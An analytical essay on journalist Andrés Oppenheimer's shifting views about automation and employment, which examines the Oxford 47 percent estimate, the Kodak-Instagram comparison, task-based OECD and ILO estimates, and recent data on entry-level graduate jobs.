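# Andrés Oppenheimer on automation and jobs: between techno-optimism and alarm

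## The question Oppenheimer asked and the two camps he interviewed

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist who writes a syndicated foreign affairs column for the *Miami Herald* and has long hosted *Oppenheimer Presenta*, an interview programme on CNN en Español. He shared the 1987 Pulitzer Prize with the *Herald* team that uncovered the Iran-Contra scandal, and most of his books are about Latin American politics, education and innovation. In 2018 he published *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* ("Every man for himself!"), about what automation will do to jobs. Vintage published Ezra Fitz's English translation, *The Robots Are Coming!*, in April 2019.

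The central question of *The Robots Are Coming!* (Oppenheimer, 2019) appears in its prologue: "can we continue creating more jobs than we are eliminating?" Machines have been taking over paid work since the late eighteenth century, and so far people have always found more new jobs than they lost. Unemployment caused by machines or software taking over paid work is called technological unemployment. Techno-optimists expect new technology to create more jobs and wealth than it destroys, while techno-pessimists expect automation to destroy more jobs than it creates. The book's publisher, Penguin Random House, calls the pessimists "techno-negativists" and describes Oppenheimer as looking for a middle ground, though he called himself a techno-optimist in 2019.

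Oppenheimer travelled to centres of innovation, interviewed well-known people there and drew his own conclusions, as he had for an earlier book on innovators. He started in Oxford and went on to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America. The chapters go profession by profession, according to *¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, a summary of the Spanish edition by the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica, the schools office of the State of Mexico. In Tokyo, humanoid robots named Pepper greeted him at a sushi restaurant and a bank.

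This kind of reporting is good at showing what a machine can do on the day of the visit, but much weaker on how many people will lose their work to it, and some of the people who explain the machine have something to sell. In a May 2017 column, *Are the robots coming after your job?* (Star Tribune, 2017), Oppenheimer described a robot that led him to the light bulbs in a Lowe's home improvement store. Marco Mascorro, whose company made the robot, assured him that it had eliminated no jobs and had only spared the staff some dull inventory work. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *The Robots Are Coming!*, called the book a "breezy, superficial survey". That is harsh, but demonstrations cannot show how many jobs will be lost overall. Oppenheimer relied on other people's research for that, especially one paper.

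### The Oxford study

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford wanted to know how many existing jobs computers might be able to take over. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they rated 702 American occupations. They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day, given enough data, could perform all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 37 of the 70 got a 1.

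Next they described every occupation by nine scores from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database of what each kind of work involves. The scores covered three abilities that machines lacked in 2013:

- perception and manipulation, such as finger dexterity or working in cramped spaces
- creative intelligence, such as originality
- social intelligence, such as negotiation, persuasion and caring for others

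A statistical model (a Gaussian process classifier) learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the scores went together with the labels. It then assigned each of the 702 occupations a value *f*, a sort of hidden "automatability", and a logistic formula turned that value into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

When *f* is zero, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as *f* increases. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high-risk, those below 0.3 as low-risk and the rest as medium-risk, then added up how many people worked in each group in 2010. The high-risk group accounted for 47 percent of employment, the medium-risk group for 19 percent and the low-risk group for 33 percent. The 702 occupations employed about 138 million people, so 47 percent is about 65 million jobs.

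Trained on half of the hand labels, the model predicted the other half well, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. But this score measures agreement with the researchers' own judgement. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion* raises the difficulty that nobody had a list of truly automatable occupations to check against. If the researchers at the Oxford workshop misjudged what machines could do, the model repeated their error across the whole labour market.

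A job in the high-risk group is one whose work machines could technically take over "perhaps" within "a decade or two". Frey and Osborne wrote that "we make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and political resistance, all of which affect whether an employer automates work that a machine could do. They also considered only the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, so their results could not include new occupations. Oppenheimer asked whether new jobs will outnumber lost ones, and the 47 percent figure covers at most the lost ones.

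The number is fragile even as a measure of technical risk. The Oxford method gave one score to everyone with the same job title, though they often do different tasks. In 2016, economists who allowed for such differences estimated that 9 percent of US workers were at high risk, according to *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021).

Oppenheimer's prologue at first stays close to the Oxford researchers' wording, with 47 percent of US jobs "at risk" over the next fifteen to twenty years. Some paragraphs later, describing his trip to Oxford to meet the two men, he credits them with "predicting that 47 percent of current jobs will disappear in the near future." This turns a risk into a certainty and drops the limit to the United States. The translator can't be to blame, since the blurb for the Spanish audiobook of *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* opens with the flat statement that robots or smart computers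 will replace 47 percent of jobs. Portal Automotriz (2019), reporting on his presentation of the book at a business forum, also gave the figure as jobs that "were going to disappear". The INET Oxford profile of Frey, one of the two researchers, has the more careful "exposed to automation". Frey endorsed the English edition of Oppenheimer's book, so he seems not to have minded the change much.

### The techno-optimists

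The optimists' main argument is historical, and Frey and Osborne supply some of the best examples for it. In 1589 William Lee invented a knitting machine and sought a patent from Elizabeth I, who refused because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects. Over the following centuries machines did ruin many crafts, but they also made goods much cheaper to produce. Two artisans once needed 118 hours of labour to make a plough, while a mechanised factory with 52 workers needed 3.75 hours per plough. At Ford, the assembly line of 1913 split one man's job among 29 workers and cut the total working time by 34 percent, which helped make cars affordable for ordinary families.

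When a product takes less labour, its price tends to fall. People then buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, which someone also has to make. In an example from the book, cart drivers protested against Henry Ford's cars because they feared losing their living. They were right that cart work would disappear, but they could hardly have foreseen the new jobs for mechanics, road builders and petrol station workers. The argument depends most on the assumption that new demand will be for work that people still do better or more cheaply than machines. History shows only that this has happened so far.

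It also happened slowly, though economic historians disagree about how British workers fared in the Industrial Revolution. Real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850 according to one estimate cited by Frey and Osborne, but another estimate is that working-class living standards rose by less than 15 percent between 1770 and 1870. If the lower figure is right, many displaced artisans died before living standards had improved much.

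A favourite modern example is the cash machine. When it spread in the 1980s, bank employees panicked and many people predicted the end of their jobs. Instead, as the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica summarises Oppenheimer's account, cashiers moved on to more sophisticated work such as selling loans and mortgages. This is a fair example of how automation can take over a task (one of the activities that make up a job) without abolishing the job. It is less reassuring about banking as a whole, because Oppenheimer expects online banking and branch closures to threaten bank employees far more than robot receptionists will.

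José Luis Cordeiro was among the most optimistic people Oppenheimer met. He is a Venezuelan futurist affiliated with Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institution that teaches about emerging technology. Cordeiro does not worry about what the jobs of the future will be, and suggested that people might one day work as gardeners on Mars. Optimists often treat such vagueness as harmless, since nobody in 1900 could have listed the occupations of 2000 either. Their forecast therefore rests on a long historical record rather than a specific account of where the next jobs will come from.

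The McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, was more cautiously optimistic. In his 2017 column, Oppenheimer reported its estimate that automation might affect 46 percent of jobs in the United States and more than half in Mexico, Colombia and Peru. The American figure is close to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent but means something different, because McKinsey expected machines to take over parts of most jobs and to automate only 5 percent of the world's jobs completely. It expected most people to work alongside robots that did the tedious parts.

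### The techno-pessimists

Martin Ford, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, is a leading techno-pessimist in the book. He is convinced that intelligent machines will eliminate many more jobs. Oppenheimer put the optimists' objections to him, asking why it would be bad for machines to take over repetitive work when world poverty has fallen during recent decades of fast technical change and working hours have been getting shorter anyway. This is a good question about living standards, but it does not quite answer Ford's point, because shorter hours are pleasant only for people who still have an income.

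Vivek Wadhwa, a futurist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the pessimists' case to Oppenheimer most plainly. "The problem is that everything is happening at the same time," he said in the 2017 column. He granted that automation would create some new jobs, but thought they would be "a tiny fraction of the ones we will lose." In earlier transitions, workers whose trade collapsed could look for jobs in sectors that machines had not yet reached, as farm hands did in factories. Wadhwa worries that shops, banks, law firms and trucking would all shed workers together, leaving them nowhere obvious to go. Most of the economists and futurists Oppenheimer interviewed in Silicon Valley said technology had always produced more jobs than it killed, but conceded that it was now moving so fast that it might raise unemployment.

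The answer depends on how quickly automation replaces workers, which a list of affected professions does not measure. A bank and a trucking company may both experiment with automation in the same year but start replacing workers twenty years apart. Frey and Osborne expected the changes to come in two waves, with a "technological plateau" between them, because machines would still struggle with dexterity and then with creative and social skills. That was a reasonable guess in 2013, but language models have since made the prediction about creative skills look doubtful, which helps Wadhwa's side of the argument.

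In the prologue, Oppenheimer also writes that Bill Gates of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook now admit that technological unemployment could become the century's biggest global challenge. The remarks he quotes are weaker than that. Zuckerberg (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Commencement address at Harvard*, said that "technology and automation are eliminating many jobs", and that his generation would have to deal with tens of millions of jobs lost to technologies like self-driving trucks. His next sentence was "But we have the potential to do so much more together." He then proposed large public projects and continuous education, and suggested exploring a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody.

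Gates is closer to the pessimists. In 2014 he told an audience at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that in twenty years "labor demand for lots of skill sets will be substantially lower". According to the transcript in the Heron Foundation's *Field Notes*, he was arguing that governments should tax consumption instead of payrolls if machines are going to become more attractive than workers. Three years later he proposed a tax on robots, which, according to Fortune (2017), he hoped would slow automation and pay to retrain displaced workers for jobs in health care and education. He presumably expected those jobs to exist, since he wanted to retrain people for them.

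### Kodak and Instagram

The pessimists also argue that the firms that win from new technology employ hardly anyone. Oppenheimer's leading example is Kodak. He writes in the prologue that it employed 140,000 people and that Instagram, a start-up with 13, pushed it into bankruptcy in 2012. He also compares Blockbuster, which had 60,000 employees, with Netflix, which had 30. The Kodak comparison was already well known when he used it. The technology writer Jaron Lanier had made it in his book *Who Owns the Future?*, and DIYPhotography's *Kodak & Instagram* quotes the passage, in which Lanier ends by asking where all those jobs went.

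Most of the Kodak jobs disappeared before Instagram launched in October 2010. Kodak's worldwide staff peaked at 145,000 in 1988, with 40 percent of them outside the United States, as the Progressive Policy Institute found in the company's annual reports. Staff fell to 86,000 by 1998 and 18,800 by 2011, according to figures collected by Truth or Fiction. In Kodak's home city of Rochester, New York, the decline began after 1982, while film sales were still growing. CGR's *Rochester's Middlin Economy* attributes it to competition, higher productivity and the outsourcing of side activities, and the outsourced jobs may now be on other companies' payrolls.

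Instagram is a place to share photographs, and other companies make the cameras, phones, memory cards and servers, so it did not take over Kodak's business either. TechnoLlama's *How many people were employed in the taking of this picture?* lists four makers of memory cards with 12,000 employees between them, and Fujifilm with another 35,000. The number 13 is therefore wrong, but the right number can't be worked out from this list. Fujifilm was making film long before digital cameras, and the list doesn't show how many of the jobs are new or depend on photography. The optimists in Oppenheimer's book made the same objection to comparing AT&T's old workforce of 758,000 with Google's 55,000, since the comparison ignores the jobs that Google creates indirectly in other firms.

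The comparison also takes Kodak near its peak and Instagram soon after its founding. Kodak took 65 years to reach 100,000 employees, by the Progressive Policy Institute's count, and Amazon took 17. To measure digital photography's effect on employment, one would have to count the jobs lost at Kodak, its suppliers and the shops where its workers spent their wages. One would then compare these with the jobs gained at every firm that makes or uses digital cameras, and the jobs created because people stopped paying for film and bought other things. Two headcounts don't include most of these jobs. The comparison is more useful for showing who gets the money. Facebook agreed to pay a billion dollars for Instagram in 2012, about 77 million for each employee, whereas Kodak's revenue had supported tens of thousands of middle-class households. That was a large part of Lanier's complaint, and it holds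 even though the comparison is a poor measure of jobs.

Rochester is closer to a real test because it bore the full impact of Kodak's decline. The company's local workforce fell from 60,000 in the 1980s to about 7,000 around the time of the bankruptcy, CBS News reported. Over roughly the same period, total employment in the metropolitan area rose from 414,000 to around 520,000, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute (2021), and it grew faster than the population. But inequality in the city grew and poverty remained high. The employment trend also depends on the years chosen. Between 2000 and 2010, the area lost 43,000 manufacturing jobs, and CGR found that growth in the rest of the local economy did not make up for them.

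## Optimism about the long term, alarm about the short term

After listening to both optimists and pessimists, Oppenheimer agreed with the optimists about the long term and the pessimists about the short term. "In the long term, I am a techno-optimist," he said in *Is Latin America Ready for the Robot Revolution?*, an Americas Quarterly interview about the English edition of his book. He said technology had always created more jobs than it eliminated and expected this to continue, but "the problem will be the short term."

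He had held much the same view since at least May 2015, when he wrote a column defending the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned free-trade agreement between twelve countries in Asia and the Americas. Its opponents feared that factories would move to Vietnam or Malaysia. Oppenheimer answered that robots threatened far more jobs than cheap imports did, and cited Martin Ford and the Oxford study. He also presented the optimists' side, and hoped that people would learn new skills, work fewer hours and lead more satisfying lives. Vivek Wadhwa, who was gloomy in 2017, told him for the 2015 column that he was worried about unemployment but excited about having more time for education and recreation.

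Oppenheimer gave varying timelines for the threat to jobs. In the 2015 column he wrote that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk within ten years. A year later he changed this to twenty years, and in the book to fifteen to twenty. By 2025, machines had replaced far fewer than 47 percent of American workers, though he had written only of a risk.

In the prologue of *The Robots Are Coming!*, Oppenheimer is also optimistic about the long term and alarmed about the short term, but he is less confident in his optimism. He writes that what he learned on his travels "at once surprised and scared me". He takes comfort from the industries that past technologies created, then adds that "there is no guarantee" the trend will continue. He also tells readers not to be fooled by the low US unemployment of 2018, because the damage might come as slowly falling wages instead.

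In 2020 Oppenheimer thought the pandemic was speeding up the disruption he expected in the short term. *With COVID-19 and robots, we're being fast-forwarded into the new world* begins with an email from the *Miami Herald*'s publisher announcing that the paper was giving up its office. He expected supermarkets to install more automatic tills and factories to buy more robots, because human workers could catch the virus. Robots were also getting cheaper. According to Americas Quarterly, the consultancy Bain & Company had found that an industrial robot cost 5.3 years of a worker's salary in 2010 and 1.5 years' in 2016. In 2020 Oppenheimer wrote that many cost less than one year's wages. He still bet that people would "keep living longer and better", but warned that the transition would be "brutally quick and, often, traumatic."

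### Jobs that change and jobs that disappear overnight

Oppenheimer does not expect permanent mass unemployment, mainly because he thinks most jobs will change rather than vanish. Penguin Random House reports that he called himself a "cautious optimist" for this reason. In *¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, he writes that every job includes some activities that machines will take over. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher, gave him a half-joking rule for which jobs will survive: if you can easily explain your job, a machine can do it.

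Oppenheimer gives the example of dermatologists, who used to spend much of their time examining spots on people's skin to decide which might be cancerous. Phone apps can now do this from a photograph. He expects dermatologists to specialise in treating skin cancer with the help of algorithms and robots, which will require them to study more statistics. According to the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica's summary of his chapter on education, teachers will leave much of the teaching of mathematics, history and geography to machines and become motivators, counsellors and moral guides. Bank cashiers had already gone through a similar change when cash machines arrived.

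Journalism is a more awkward example. The *Washington Post* has a program called Heliograf that writes election reports, and its editor told an interviewer that it frees reporters for more thorough stories. But according to US Labor Department figures in the book, the number of American journalists fell from 66,000 to 41,000 in a decade. Most of these jobs disappeared because readers turned to free news on the internet, not because of robot reporters. Still, the remaining reporters may well have had more interesting work even as the profession lost 25,000 jobs.

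Oppenheimer's own work changed in a similar way. When he recorded his television programme in Miami in 2015, technicians in a control room in Atlanta already operated the cameras. He told a business audience in León, Mexico, that by 2019 he was translating his columns into English with an electronic translator, Portal Automotriz reported. He kept his job, but the camera operators in his studio lost theirs, and a human translator might otherwise have translated his columns.

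Other jobs disappear all at once. While Oppenheimer was finishing the book, a machine replaced Irma overnight at the parking garage in central Miami where she was a cashier. He told Americas Quarterly that a parking-lot clerk in this position "only has 24 hours to reinvent herself." Taking payments was nearly the whole job, so little other work remained once a machine could do that.

Most jobs are less simple than Irma's, and there the difference between "transformed" and "eliminated" depends partly on how many people the employer still needs. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that ten people do the same job and software takes over 60 percent of the work. The remaining 40 percent is enough for four people. All ten original jobs have changed, and six of them are gone unless the firm finds more work to do. In general,

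jobs afterwards = jobs before × (1 − s) × g

where s is the share of the work that software does and g is the factor by which output grows. To keep everybody employed, g has to be 1 / (1 − s). For s = 0.6 this is 2.5, so customers would have to buy two and a half times as much as before.

They sometimes do buy much more. In his 2015 column, Oppenheimer wrote that American banks opened 43 percent more city branches after cash machines arrived, and that the number of bank employees grew. By the formula, 43 percent more branches can make up for a 30 percent cut in the staff of each branch, even without new work such as selling loans. Medicine might need a much larger increase. Oppenheimer doesn't think the forecasts of Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor, mean that 80 percent of doctors will lose their jobs. But if machines did take over 80 percent of doctors' work, demand for care would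 have to grow to five times its current level to keep every doctor busy, unless doctors spent longer with each patient.

In farming, demand could not keep up with productivity. When Oppenheimer doubted the Oxford ranking, Frey and Osborne reminded him that the United States had 12 million farmers in 1910 and only 700,000 in 2010, though the population had tripled. Leaving aside trade in food, each farmer was feeding about fifty times as many people. Nobody can eat fifty times as much, so most farm jobs disappeared, and the workers or their children found jobs elsewhere. Oppenheimer thought this was a good point, and it is good evidence for his long-term optimism. But the change took a hundred years, which gave many families time to leave farming between one generation and the next, while Irma had a day to adjust.

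The ten people could also keep their jobs by sharing the remaining work. Each would work 16 hours a week instead of 40, which is roughly the future Oppenheimer hopes for. To earn the same income, they would need two and a half times the hourly wage. The employer could pay this only if customers, shareholders and whoever sells the software left most of the gain to the staff.

It also matters which of the ten go. In 2016 the law firm DLA Piper began using software to analyse contracts, a task it had previously given to newly hired young lawyers. A partner's job in such a firm may only change, while the entry-level job a graduate is looking for may no longer exist.

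### Estimates by task

Waiting tables shows why economists objected to scoring whole occupations, since some parts of the job could be easy to automate and others hard. Osborne told Oppenheimer that he and Frey had labelled waitresses as hard to automate because they thought personal contact was essential to the job, but the algorithm classed the work as routine. Oppenheimer was astonished by the score of more than 90 percent and asked how a machine would deal with a diner who wanted to swap one dish for another. Diners at chains like Chili's and Applebee's, however, were already ordering and paying on tablets.

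*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a 2016 working paper that scored jobs by task, found that an average of 9 percent of jobs were automatable across 21 countries, the same share as in the estimate for the United States alone. The figure was 6 percent in South Korea and 12 percent in Austria. A later OECD study of 32 countries found that 14 percent of jobs were highly vulnerable, with at least a 70 percent chance of automation. Another 32 percent had a chance between 50 and 70 percent, according to the Center for Jobs. Frey and Osborne also used the 70 percent threshold, so their 47 percent should be compared with the 14 percent.

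All these figures are now out of date, because the researchers were judging the machines of the 2010s. In *Generative AI and jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) built an index of exposure to generative AI for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. They sorted occupations into four levels of exposure by how many of their tasks AI could do. According to the summary by Párraga Pérez (2025), *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, about 25 percent of the world's workers are in jobs with some exposure, and only 3.3 percent are in the highest category. Clerical workers are the most exposed. The share of workers with some exposure is 11 percent in low-income countries and 34 percent in wealthy ones, according to Aix-Marseille Université's *Generative AI and Jobs*.

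In *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, the ILO says it expects most exposed jobs to change rather than disappear. Oppenheimer makes this claim almost word for word, and the estimates by task support him. They offer less reassurance about employment, because an index of exposure can't show how many workers an employer will keep. The ten jobs in the illustration would all count as transformed, whether the employer kept ten people or four. The ILO's researchers were also rating AI as it was in early 2025, and it has improved a great deal since.

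Task-based estimates weaken Oppenheimer's case for short-term alarm, or at least his favourite figure for it. He alarms readers with the 47 percent figure, but he reassures them by splitting jobs into tasks, which makes the share of jobs at high risk much smaller.

### Blaming immigrants and trade

Oppenheimer also thought that short-term disruption could do lasting political damage. In the prologue he argues that discontent among workers in older industries helped nationalist, protectionist and anti-globalisation movements grow in the United States and Europe. He writes that Donald Trump won the 2016 election partly by exploiting these workers' anxieties and blaming undocumented immigrants for lost jobs and lower wages, when the real cause was automation.

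He had made the same complaint about trade during the campaign. In *Trump's No. 1 lie about Mexico and jobs*, a July 2016 column written from Oxford and published in the Lawrence Journal-World, he criticised Trump's plan for a 35 percent tax on Mexican imports. He argued that companies forced to leave Mexico would replace their workers there with robots and bring few jobs back to Ohio or Wisconsin. He also accused Hillary Clinton of misleading voters, though to a lesser extent. Frey told him that no country had become prosperous by protecting jobs in declining industries, and that the United States should train its displaced workers for new ones.

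Some economists shared the worry. Lawrence Katz, who had worked at the US Labor Department, said in *The long-term jobs killer is not China* (2016) that automating without support for workers was "a recipe for blaming immigrants and trade". Katz's version is more careful because it is about what people blame when they get no help. It would hold even if trade had destroyed some of the jobs.

Oppenheimer tends to write as if automation were the only cause of job losses. Yet he ends the 2016 column by referring to jobs that will disappear "because of offshoring or automation", so he evidently knew that some had moved abroad. His evidence on immigration is also thin. He points out that the number of undocumented immigrants had fallen since 2008, which makes it hard to blame new arrivals for later job losses, but he says little about wages before then. He gives no figures on how workers in automated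 industries voted. Job anxiety plausibly helped Trump, but the prologue doesn't establish how much.

### How reviewers took his optimism

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer, welcomed Oppenheimer as "a fellow member of the AI Optimists Club". His endorsement appears on Penguin Random House's page for the book, along with one from Wadhwa, who called it by far the best book on the subject. Both endorsements are promotional, and Oppenheimer had interviewed Wadhwa. Kirkus Reviews, which had no such connection, also liked the book and thought it presented both sides.

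The Publishers Weekly reviewer was less convinced, writing that Oppenheimer "glosses over reasons to doubt" his optimism and citing truck drivers, who would have no obvious replacement jobs if their whole profession disappeared. The reviewer in the New York Journal of Books admired the reporting but found little evidence for the last chapter, "Eventually, Automation Will Make the World a Better Place". He also noted that Oppenheimer interviewed few workers. This is a fair criticism of a book about losing one's job, and the example of Irma supports it, since Oppenheimer knew her only from driving past her booth.

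Oppenheimer's long-term optimism is consistent with his short-term alarm, because employment can fall for years and recover later. Something like this happened to many trades in the Industrial Revolution. But he never makes clear how long the short term is. In his last chapter, he expects countries to find a solution after "some years" of technological unemployment. Savings and benefits might support people for two or three years, but twenty years is half a working life, and a truck driver who loses a job at 45 may reach retirement age before employment recovers.

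He also changes what he is optimistic about. In Americas Quarterly he predicts more jobs, but in the last chapter he writes that countries will cope either by educating people for decent work or by supporting those who can't find any. He adds that everyone will have more time for conversation, books and music. This later prediction is about living standards and could come true even if the techno-pessimists are right about jobs, though it depends on governments paying for the support.

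Oppenheimer's reason for alarm is the hardest part of his view to reconcile with his long-term optimism. He told the audience in León that people had thousands of years to go from hunting to farming and a hundred to go from factories to services, but now "there is no time left". If the intervals keep getting shorter, machines may be able to do the new jobs before displaced workers have finished training for them. The short-term disruption would then never end, and his optimism assumes that it will.

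## Why he became less optimistic in 2025

Oppenheimer began to doubt his long-term optimism in *AI may cause a college graduate job crisis*, a *Miami Herald* column that MIT (2025) dates to 23 May. He wrote that in 2018 he had been "a cautious techno-optimist" who tended to believe the technology industry's "mantra" that innovation adds more jobs than it removes. He was now "not so sure", and attributed the change to conversations with Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, and other experts he did not name.

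Most of the column is about young people. Oppenheimer reassured veteran office workers but warned recent graduates, because he thinks AI can replace entry-level office jobs most easily. Most graduates start out doing repetitive research and number-crunching, which is what AI does best. In a LinkedIn survey of 3,000 executives, 63 percent agreed that AI would eventually eliminate the jobs entry-level employees do now. This is what executives expect, and "eventually" could mean almost any date. The ADP Research Institute, which specialises in labour market data, had also reported that young graduates were finding it harder to get a job. Oppenheimer ruled out a glut of graduates as the cause, since full-time enrolment at American universities had been falling.

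### The unemployment figures

He cited data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to argue that a crisis was "very close". Unemployment among US college graduates had risen 30 percent since September 2022, from 2 to 2.6 percent, while unemployment in the general population had risen 18 percent, from 3.4 to 4 percent.

These percentages make the two groups look more different than they are. Both rates rose by 0.6 percentage points, which is six more unemployed people per thousand in each group. The graduates' increase looks bigger only because they started from a lower rate:

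0.6 / 2.0 = 30 percent, but 0.6 / 3.4 = 18 percent

The 2.6 percent also covers the wrong people. It must be the rate for graduates of all ages, many of whom left university decades ago, because the New York Fed's rate for recent graduates was between 5 and 6 percent throughout 2025. That range comes from *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?*, a March 2026 article by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that considers the fear of mass job losses a panic.

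The right figure would have helped Oppenheimer's case. In December 2025, 5.6 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with about 4 percent of all workers. In May 2026, *'We've given them the short end of the stick'* (Fore, 2026) again gave 5.6 percent for graduates aged 22 to 27, against 4.2 percent for all workers. But a year after the column, recent graduates' unemployment rate was still well below its peaks of 7.9 percent in 2010 and 13.4 percent in June 2020. The rate understates their difficulties, since a graduate who settles for a job in a café counts as employed.

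Mixing up the two groups also affects the column's one reassurance about education. Oppenheimer writes that people with college diplomas are much less likely to be unemployed than the general population, which is true of graduates as a whole but not of recent ones. For an eighteen-year-old deciding whether to study, the useful comparison is between recent graduates and young workers without a bachelor's degree. Unemployment among those workers was between 7 and 8 percent in 2025, so a degree still helped, though less than the column implies.

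### What Acemoglu told him

Oppenheimer had asked Acemoglu how AI would affect all jobs, including his own. Acemoglu did not think experienced lawyers, accountants, physicians, teachers or journalists would lose their jobs to AI, at least not over the next ten years. He said AI would take over parts of their work, but added, "I would not want an A.I. to represent me in court."

Acemoglu based his forecast on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. A doctor learns a lot from a patient's body language, how they describe a pain and how different parts of their body react to touch. The argument reverses Anders Sandberg's half-joking rule: if you can't explain your job, a machine will struggle to learn it. AI has improved a great deal since then, and his ten-year forecast now looks less likely to hold for accountants, who work mostly with records,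 than for doctors who have to examine patients.

Acemoglu began his answer about young people with "Well, I'm worried, I wouldn't hide that from you." His worry also casts some doubt on his reassurance about experienced professionals, who picked up much of their tacit knowledge in the kind of entry-level job that AI now threatens. A law firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but may have trouble finding seniors in ten years.

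Acemoglu partly blamed the small group of technology leaders who dominate the industry. He thinks they are building AI that helps companies cut costs by eliminating jobs, rather than tools that raise productivity and create more jobs. Jeff DeGraff, a business professor at the University of Michigan, made a similar complaint at a conference in May 2026. According to Fore, he said companies were using AI mainly to do things "better, cheaper, faster", which would remove many first jobs. If Acemoglu and DeGraff are right, the losses depend on decisions that people could make differently, whereas Oppenheimer's talk of a "tsunami" of automation in 2019 suggested something nobody decides on.

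None of this fully explains why he changed his mind about the long term. Acemoglu was worried about people entering the labour market now, and Oppenheimer had always expected a painful short term, so a few bad years for graduates would have fitted his 2018 view. To doubt that technology creates more jobs in the end, he needed a reason to think that new jobs would stop appearing.

### Ford's assembly line and the supermarket checkout

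He still believed, as he wrote in his book, that carriage makers and stable hands lost work because of Ford's cars, but road building and other new industries grew. He became less optimistic because when a supermarket replaces a cashier with an automated checkout machine today, "that job usually just disappears."

But Oppenheimer counts indirect jobs only for Ford. He includes the road builders, who did not work in Ford's factory. At the supermarket he looks only at the cashier, although somebody has to design, build, install and repair the machine, and customers may spend money elsewhere if the shop lowers its prices. If he had treated Ford the same way, he would have counted only the stable hand. He knew this objection, because the optimists in his own book had raised it against the comparison of AT&T with Google.

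The two cases also differ greatly in scale, since cars changed where people lived and worked, while a checkout machine is a minor piece of shop equipment. A fairer comparison would be between cars and AI as a whole, including the data centres it needs much as cars needed roads. Oppenheimer also had this kind of evidence well before 2025. A similar machine had replaced Irma at the Miami parking garage while he was finishing his book, and he remained an optimist.

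Acemoglu's own research offers a better version of the argument. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), he and the economist Pascual Restrepo distinguish several effects of new technology on the demand for workers. Leaving aside shifts between industries, the main ones are:

change in demand for labour = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

The displacement effect is the work that machines take from people. The productivity effect comes from lower costs, which leave customers or firms with more money to spend, partly on things that people make. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage, such as repairing cars after 1913. Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace workers. These displace as many workers as a brilliant machine would, but they save little money, so the productivity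 effect is small.

To use invented numbers, suppose a cashier costs a supermarket $30,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs $27,000. The supermarket saves $3,000. Even if it passes all of this on to customers and they spend it entirely on other people's labour, the money pays for only a tenth of a similar job. If the machine cost $6,000, the saving would pay for four fifths of one. Some of the money spent on the machine also becomes wages for the people who make and service it, so the actual loss of work is smaller in both cases. The saving from a self-service till may be especially small, because customers do much of the cashier's work unpaid.

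Oppenheimer was wrong to leave out the indirect jobs, but he may be right that a checkout creates few of them. Whether this carries over to AI depends on how good AI is. A mediocre chatbot that replaces a customer service agent and annoys callers is a so-so technology, but the money saved by an AI system that does a month of legal research in an hour could create a lot of demand elsewhere. However, a system that capable might also take over the new tasks as they appear. Cars created work for mechanics and road builders because no machine could do that work without them. If AI can do most of the new work too, the historical pattern may not hold, even with fast productivity growth. This is a stronger reason to doubt the optimists than the checkout example, but Oppenheimer doesn't mention it in the column.

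### Entry-level and white-collar jobs since the column

The best support for his claim about young people came three months later, from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They used ADP payroll records to compare occupations highly exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed ones. Between 2022 and 2025, employment growth for young workers was 13 percent lower in the highly exposed occupations, according to *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or, in some cases, grew by 6 to 9 percent. Wages hardly changed.

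This evidence is much closer to Oppenheimer's claim than the unemployment figures he used, because it separates younger and older workers in the same occupation. The researchers also found that jobs were lost where AI automates people's work and gained where it helps them do more. That fits Acemoglu's view that the design of the technology matters.

AEI lists several weaknesses in the study. The comparison starts in 2022, when technology companies were about to shrink after hiring heavily in the pandemic. A hiring freeze could produce much the same pattern without any AI, since firms that stop recruiting keep their experienced staff and take on no young people. ADP's customers also grow faster than the average American firm and are more often in the Northeast, and the researchers had to leave out nearly 30 percent of the workers because their records had no job title. A 2026 International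 Monetary Fund analysis found a smaller effect in the same direction. RankiaPro (2026) reports that, in regions with more demand for AI skills, the analysis found employment 3.6 percent lower after five years in highly exposed occupations where AI does little to complement workers.

In an article arguing against alarm, ITIF says that most entry-level jobs are not office jobs and that AI won't replace novice carpenters, health aides or patrol officers. Entry-level white-collar jobs make up less than 15 percent of the US labour force. If half of them disappeared over five years, about 2.6 million would be lost each year, compared with the around 20 million people employers lay off or fire in a normal year.

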